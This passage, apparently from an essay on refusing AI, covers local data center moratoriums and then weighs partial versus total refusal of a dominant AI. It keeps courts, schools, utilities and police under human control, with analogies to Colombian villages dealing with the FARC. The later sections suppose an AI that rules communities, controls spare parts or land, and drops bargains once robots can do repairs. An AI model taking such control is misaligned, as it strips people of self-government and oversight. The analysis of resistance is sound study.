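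Communities have begun to close off the other places where a company could build a data center. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), the city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031 without having received a proposal. Early in the year, legislators proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York has since paused new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, statewide. A wider ban leaves a company fewer places to build, though it can still go to another state or country.

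President Donald Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). This is a blunt version of the warning that those who abstain will fall behind. The warning is weak here because a town can reject a data center and still use AI that runs in one elsewhere. For the same reason, campaigns against data centers are little evidence of whether people would give up AI services they relied on.

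### Partial and total refusal

A community might refuse an AI altogether, or accept its rule in general but keep certain parts of life, such as courts and schools, under human control. This is similar to Arjona's distinction between full and partial resistance.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, make a legal case for selective refusal. They argue that a government exercises public power when it uses algorithms to allocate welfare or assess criminal risk, so the people affected must authorize that use through their own institutions. Tribal governments and tenant councils could reject such tools within their own domains, and local governments could turn down federal money that required them. Individuals could refuse a system that imposed moral views on them, and they would not first have to prove that it had harmed them. These rights would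 be useful while courts could still enforce them against a government. They would not bind a dominant AI, and even now a council that had no other way to allocate housing might be unable to use them.

The most important functions to keep are probably those that would help people take back the rest.

| Function under human control | What it would preserve | How people could still lose it |
|---|---|---|
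| Courts and councils | A way to settle disputes and decide together | Judges and officials come to rely on AI advice |
| Schools | The skills to run fallback systems | Families prefer AI tutors |
| Water, food and power | Time to bargain | An AI controls the spare parts or buys the land |
| Police | People who can refuse an order | Automated forces arrive from elsewhere |

A human in charge of one of these functions may have little real control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that reviewers need enough information, skill and time to judge a decision, and must be able to reject it in practice. A judge who signs 200 AI-written rulings a day does not meet these conditions. A town could limit the number of cases per judge, or require judges to write their own reasons, and accept the delays.

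Total refusal is easier to check than partial refusal. San José's shopkeepers do not have to decide how much rice a soldier may buy, because they sell him none. "No AI" is a similarly clear rule, while "AI may advise the judge but not decide" invites small exceptions that can add up. But under total refusal people would have to give up far more, including medicines and tools that their neighbors had, and many would leave. The community would also, like San José, have no cooperation left to withdraw.

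Partial refusal is more likely to last if the AI cares little about the functions people keep. The FARC accepted many requests that didn't threaten its authority, and an AI that mainly wanted electricity might not mind who taught the children. A town that kept its judges and teachers while repairing an AI's power lines would strike much the same bargain as the Colombian villages that paid an armed group and kept their own councils. The AI could end the bargain once robots could do the repairs.
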